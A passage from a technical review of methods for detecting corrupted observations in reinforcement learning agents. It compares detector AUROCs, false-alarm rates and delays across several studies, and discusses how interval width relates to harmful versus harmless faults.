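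The remedy is to compare each score with the score at the same step of a clean episode that started from the same random seed. In an earlier benchmark, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), matching times in this way lowered the AUROC of one detector, which measures how quickly nearby trajectories diverge, from 0.90 to 0.54. It lowered PEDM's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.87.

The later study's detector, ACTI, fits one model to predict the next state from the current one and another to predict the current state from the next. Its score is the difference between their log-likelihoods, measured as a deviation from the normal difference at that step and averaged over the last 20 steps. The reverse model did not measurably improve the AUROC, and a version without it raised the alarm about two steps sooner. Averaging over 20 steps instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.04 but delayed the alarm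 by four steps.

### Results by type of corruption

The earlier benchmark applied nine faults to a DQN trained on LunarLander, with 20 episodes per fault, and scored them with eight detectors. For each fault, the table gives the results of the detector with the highest AUROC. The false alarm rate is for a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps. The delay is for a separate threshold set in advance on clean data, and a delay of 334 steps means the alarm never sounded.

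| Fault | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Some readings replaced by zero | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Readings shifted and spread out | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Readings from earlier steps (delay) | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Engine command sticks | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| All movements enlarged | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
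| Effect of one action altered | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |
| Movements gradually enlarged | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |

Detectors almost immediately caught faults that made readings look abnormal. Delayed readings were one of the two hardest faults to detect because they look ordinary, having been accurate a moment earlier. PEDM ranked enlarged movements well, but its threshold was the highest score seen on held-out clean data, and most faulty scores stayed below that for hundreds of steps. The table shows the best detector for each fault, chosen after the results were known, so a single detector would do worse overall.

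None of the detectors in either study uses action values, but the later study compares two detectors in a way that is relevant to interval width. Both predict the next state with neural networks. One scores the disagreement among an ensemble's predictions and, like a Q-value ensemble, does not compare those predictions with what happened. The other scores the error of a single network's prediction. These are their AUROCs on LunarLander, averaged over ten trained agents.

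| Fault | Ensemble disagreement | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.668 | 0.898 |
| Readings delayed | 0.518 | 0.688 |
| All movements enlarged | 0.536 | 0.686 |
| Movements gradually enlarged | 0.526 | 0.633 |

Disagreement performed close to chance at detecting three of the four faults. A Q-value ensemble may behave differently, but it shares the limitation of using only the current input.

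Mittag and colleagues based their main comparison on the four faults they could control in all six environments: random noise, missing readings, shifted readings and stuck commands.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 13% | 11 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22% | 13 |
| Prediction error, one network | 0.911 | 24% | 12 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 21% | 46 |
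| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 35% | 27 |
| Distance from the training mean | 0.827 | 39% | 53 |

The differences were greatest for weak faults. At the lowest of five fault strengths, ACTI had an AUROC of 0.923 and PEDM had 0.827. If 1% of observations were corrupted, and ACTI flagged 95% of those and 13% of the clean ones, only 7% of its alarms would be correct.

Both studies added faults to the readings in recordings of clean episodes. The agent never acted on the corrupted readings, so these tests measure how well a detector recognises corruption but cannot show whether the corruption would have done any harm.

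### Causes of misses and false alarms

No threshold on interval width can detect unreliable readings that resemble familiar states. Examples include delayed readings and a sensor that reads 0.8 when the state is 0.2. Conformal calibration doesn't help, because its guarantee holds only on average over cases like those in the calibration data.

An ensemble or quantile network can also produce narrow intervals far from its training data. In the wrong-state example, the correct bounds are $10s - 0.5$ and $10s + 0.5$ for states between 0 and 1. Suppose that a network has learned $10.1s - 0.55$ and $9.9s + 0.55$, which are between 0.9 and 1.1 apart in that range. If both lines continue beyond the range, an impossible reading of 3 gets the interval [29.75, 30.25]. This is half the normal width, around a value three times the largest possible. Checking that the reading lies between 0 and 1 would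 have caught the fault. The problem also occurs outside constructed examples, as Charpentier and colleagues' ensembles did poorly at separating states of pure noise from normal ones.

States with naturally variable returns cause false alarms. Suppose the normal width is 1 in 90% of states and 6 in the rest, and a fault in one of the less variable states triples the width to 3. A threshold of 2 detects the fault but also flags every clean observation of a variable state, while a threshold of 7 avoids these false alarms but misses the fault. The agent could divide each width by the state's normal width, but a corrupted observation may cause it to misidentify the state. Using only the epistemic part of the width avoids this problem, provided that it can be separated from the part caused by variable returns.

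A network can predict a wide return distribution even when the return does not vary at all. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) compared learned return distributions with real ones by restarting simplified Atari games from saved states, 2,000 times for each of the two best actions. The comparison focused on states where the network predicted a trade-off in risk between the two actions, so that neither was better at every quantile. Among the 2% of states with the largest predicted trade-offs, the simulated returns contradicted 66% to 84% of QR-DQN's predictions, depending on the game. In Breakout, the agent had already lost the ball in a fifth of these states. All 2,000 futures then gave the same return, but the network predicted wide distributions that differed between the actions.

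When one network predicted a large trade-off, networks trained from other random seeds reproduced a median of only 4% of its size, so each agent would probably have false alarms in different places. Averaging five networks reduced the share of refuted predictions in all three games, from 95% to 57% in the best case but only from 100% to 98% in the worst. Even then, the predictions did not track the true risk in any of the games. The audit measured differences between two actions, not interval width, so these figures are not false alarm rates.

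The method could detect real risk. In a corridor with ten choices between a safe reward and a gamble with the same mean, Prasad confirmed 97% of the differences in risk that QR-DQN predicted, and the size of the predicted differences had a correlation of 0.92 with the size of the true ones. The observation included the size of every gamble, which makes the task much easier than Breakout.

### Harmful and harmless corruption

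A detector that flags only the faults that matter may be more useful than one that flags every fault. If a camera's colours shift but the network has learned to ignore colour, the action values and the agent's choice stay the same. A detector based on how unusual the image is would still flag it. On this view, the interval should keep its normal width in such a case.

Testing the argument requires a measure of harm. If $s$ is the true state, $o$ the observation and $a^*(\cdot)$ the action that the agent considers best, a fault at a single step costs

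$$h = Q(s, a^*(s)) - Q(s, a^*(o))$$

Suppose again that the agent chooses between an action worth $10s$ and a safe one worth 5, and that the sensor reads 0.8. The agent picks the first action. If the true state is 0.6, that action is worth 6, so it is still the better choice and $h = 0$, even though the value estimate is off by 2. If the true state is 0.2, the agent gets 2 instead of 5, so $h = 3$. The interval is identical in both cases because the reading is the same. For readings that look familiar, width therefore fails to detect harm for the same reason that it fails to detect corruption.

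The argument is better supported for unfamiliar situations. Sedlmeier and colleagues found that the uncertainty of their bootstrapped networks was high where returns were low, although dropout showed no clear pattern. In Stan's experiment, the agent could cope with the small changes that left the spread the same.

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, provides the most direct test. An agent controlled generators, batteries and transformers in a simulated electricity network, and an ensemble of distributional value networks estimated epistemic uncertainty. Zhang exposed the agent to unfamiliar conditions, including noisy or manipulated sensor readings, surges in demand, cloud cover and real demand data from other places. For each episode, Zhang compared the agent with a reference policy, measuring how much less reward the agent earned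 and how much more it violated the network's safety limits. The table compares the ensemble with four detectors that measure how unusual the input features are. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a method's score ranks the episodes exactly by harm.

| Score | AUROC for unfamiliar conditions | Rank correlation with lost reward | Rank correlation with safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value ensemble | 0.986 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
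| Kernel density | 0.977 | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Distance from the mean | 0.967 | −0.16 | 0.08 |

All five scores detected unfamiliar conditions almost equally well, but only the ensemble's was clearly higher in the episodes where the agent did badly. This supports the idea that value uncertainty depends on the consequences of unfamiliar conditions as well as on how unfamiliar they are. However, the test pools all the conditions, many of which changed the real demand or sunshine instead of the readings, and Zhang does not give a separate correlation for sensor faults. The manipulated readings were chosen only to distort the estimated return or cost, but an attacker who knew about the alarm could also try to keep the uncertainty low.

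Zhang also sets the threshold according to harm. The method collects calibration states in which the agent does much worse than the reference policy, then sets the threshold so that only a small share of them have uncertainty below it. With 200 such states and a tolerance of 5%, about ten would fall below. When uncertainty exceeds the threshold, a slower controller based on mathematical optimisation takes over. Setting the threshold this way limits how many harmful states are missed, provided they resemble the calibration states, but it doesn't limit false alarms. Each ensemble needs its own threshold because the scale of the uncertainty differs between training runs.

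A wide interval need not mean that the choice of action is in doubt, even when the input is unfamiliar. Suppose three networks value two actions at (4, 3), (6, 5) and (8, 7). They disagree widely about each value, so the observation would be flagged as unreliable, but all three rank the first action higher. Stan's agent with the shortest pole may be a real case, since the spread tripled yet the agent balanced the pole for the full 500 steps. For an agent that only needs to choose well, disagreement about the difference between the two values is a better signal than the width of either interval. An operator who relies on the predicted return would still need to know how much the networks disagree about each value.

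Ignoring harmless corruption is also a problem when the fault persists, because it can become harmful later. If a sensor freezes at 0.8 while the true state drifts down from 0.8 to 0.2, the agent's choice is correct until the state passes 0.5 and wrong after that, but the interval width stays the same throughout. A detector that had learned how readings normally change over time could detect the fault while it was still harmless, if the missing movement was large enough to distinguish from the detector's usual prediction error.
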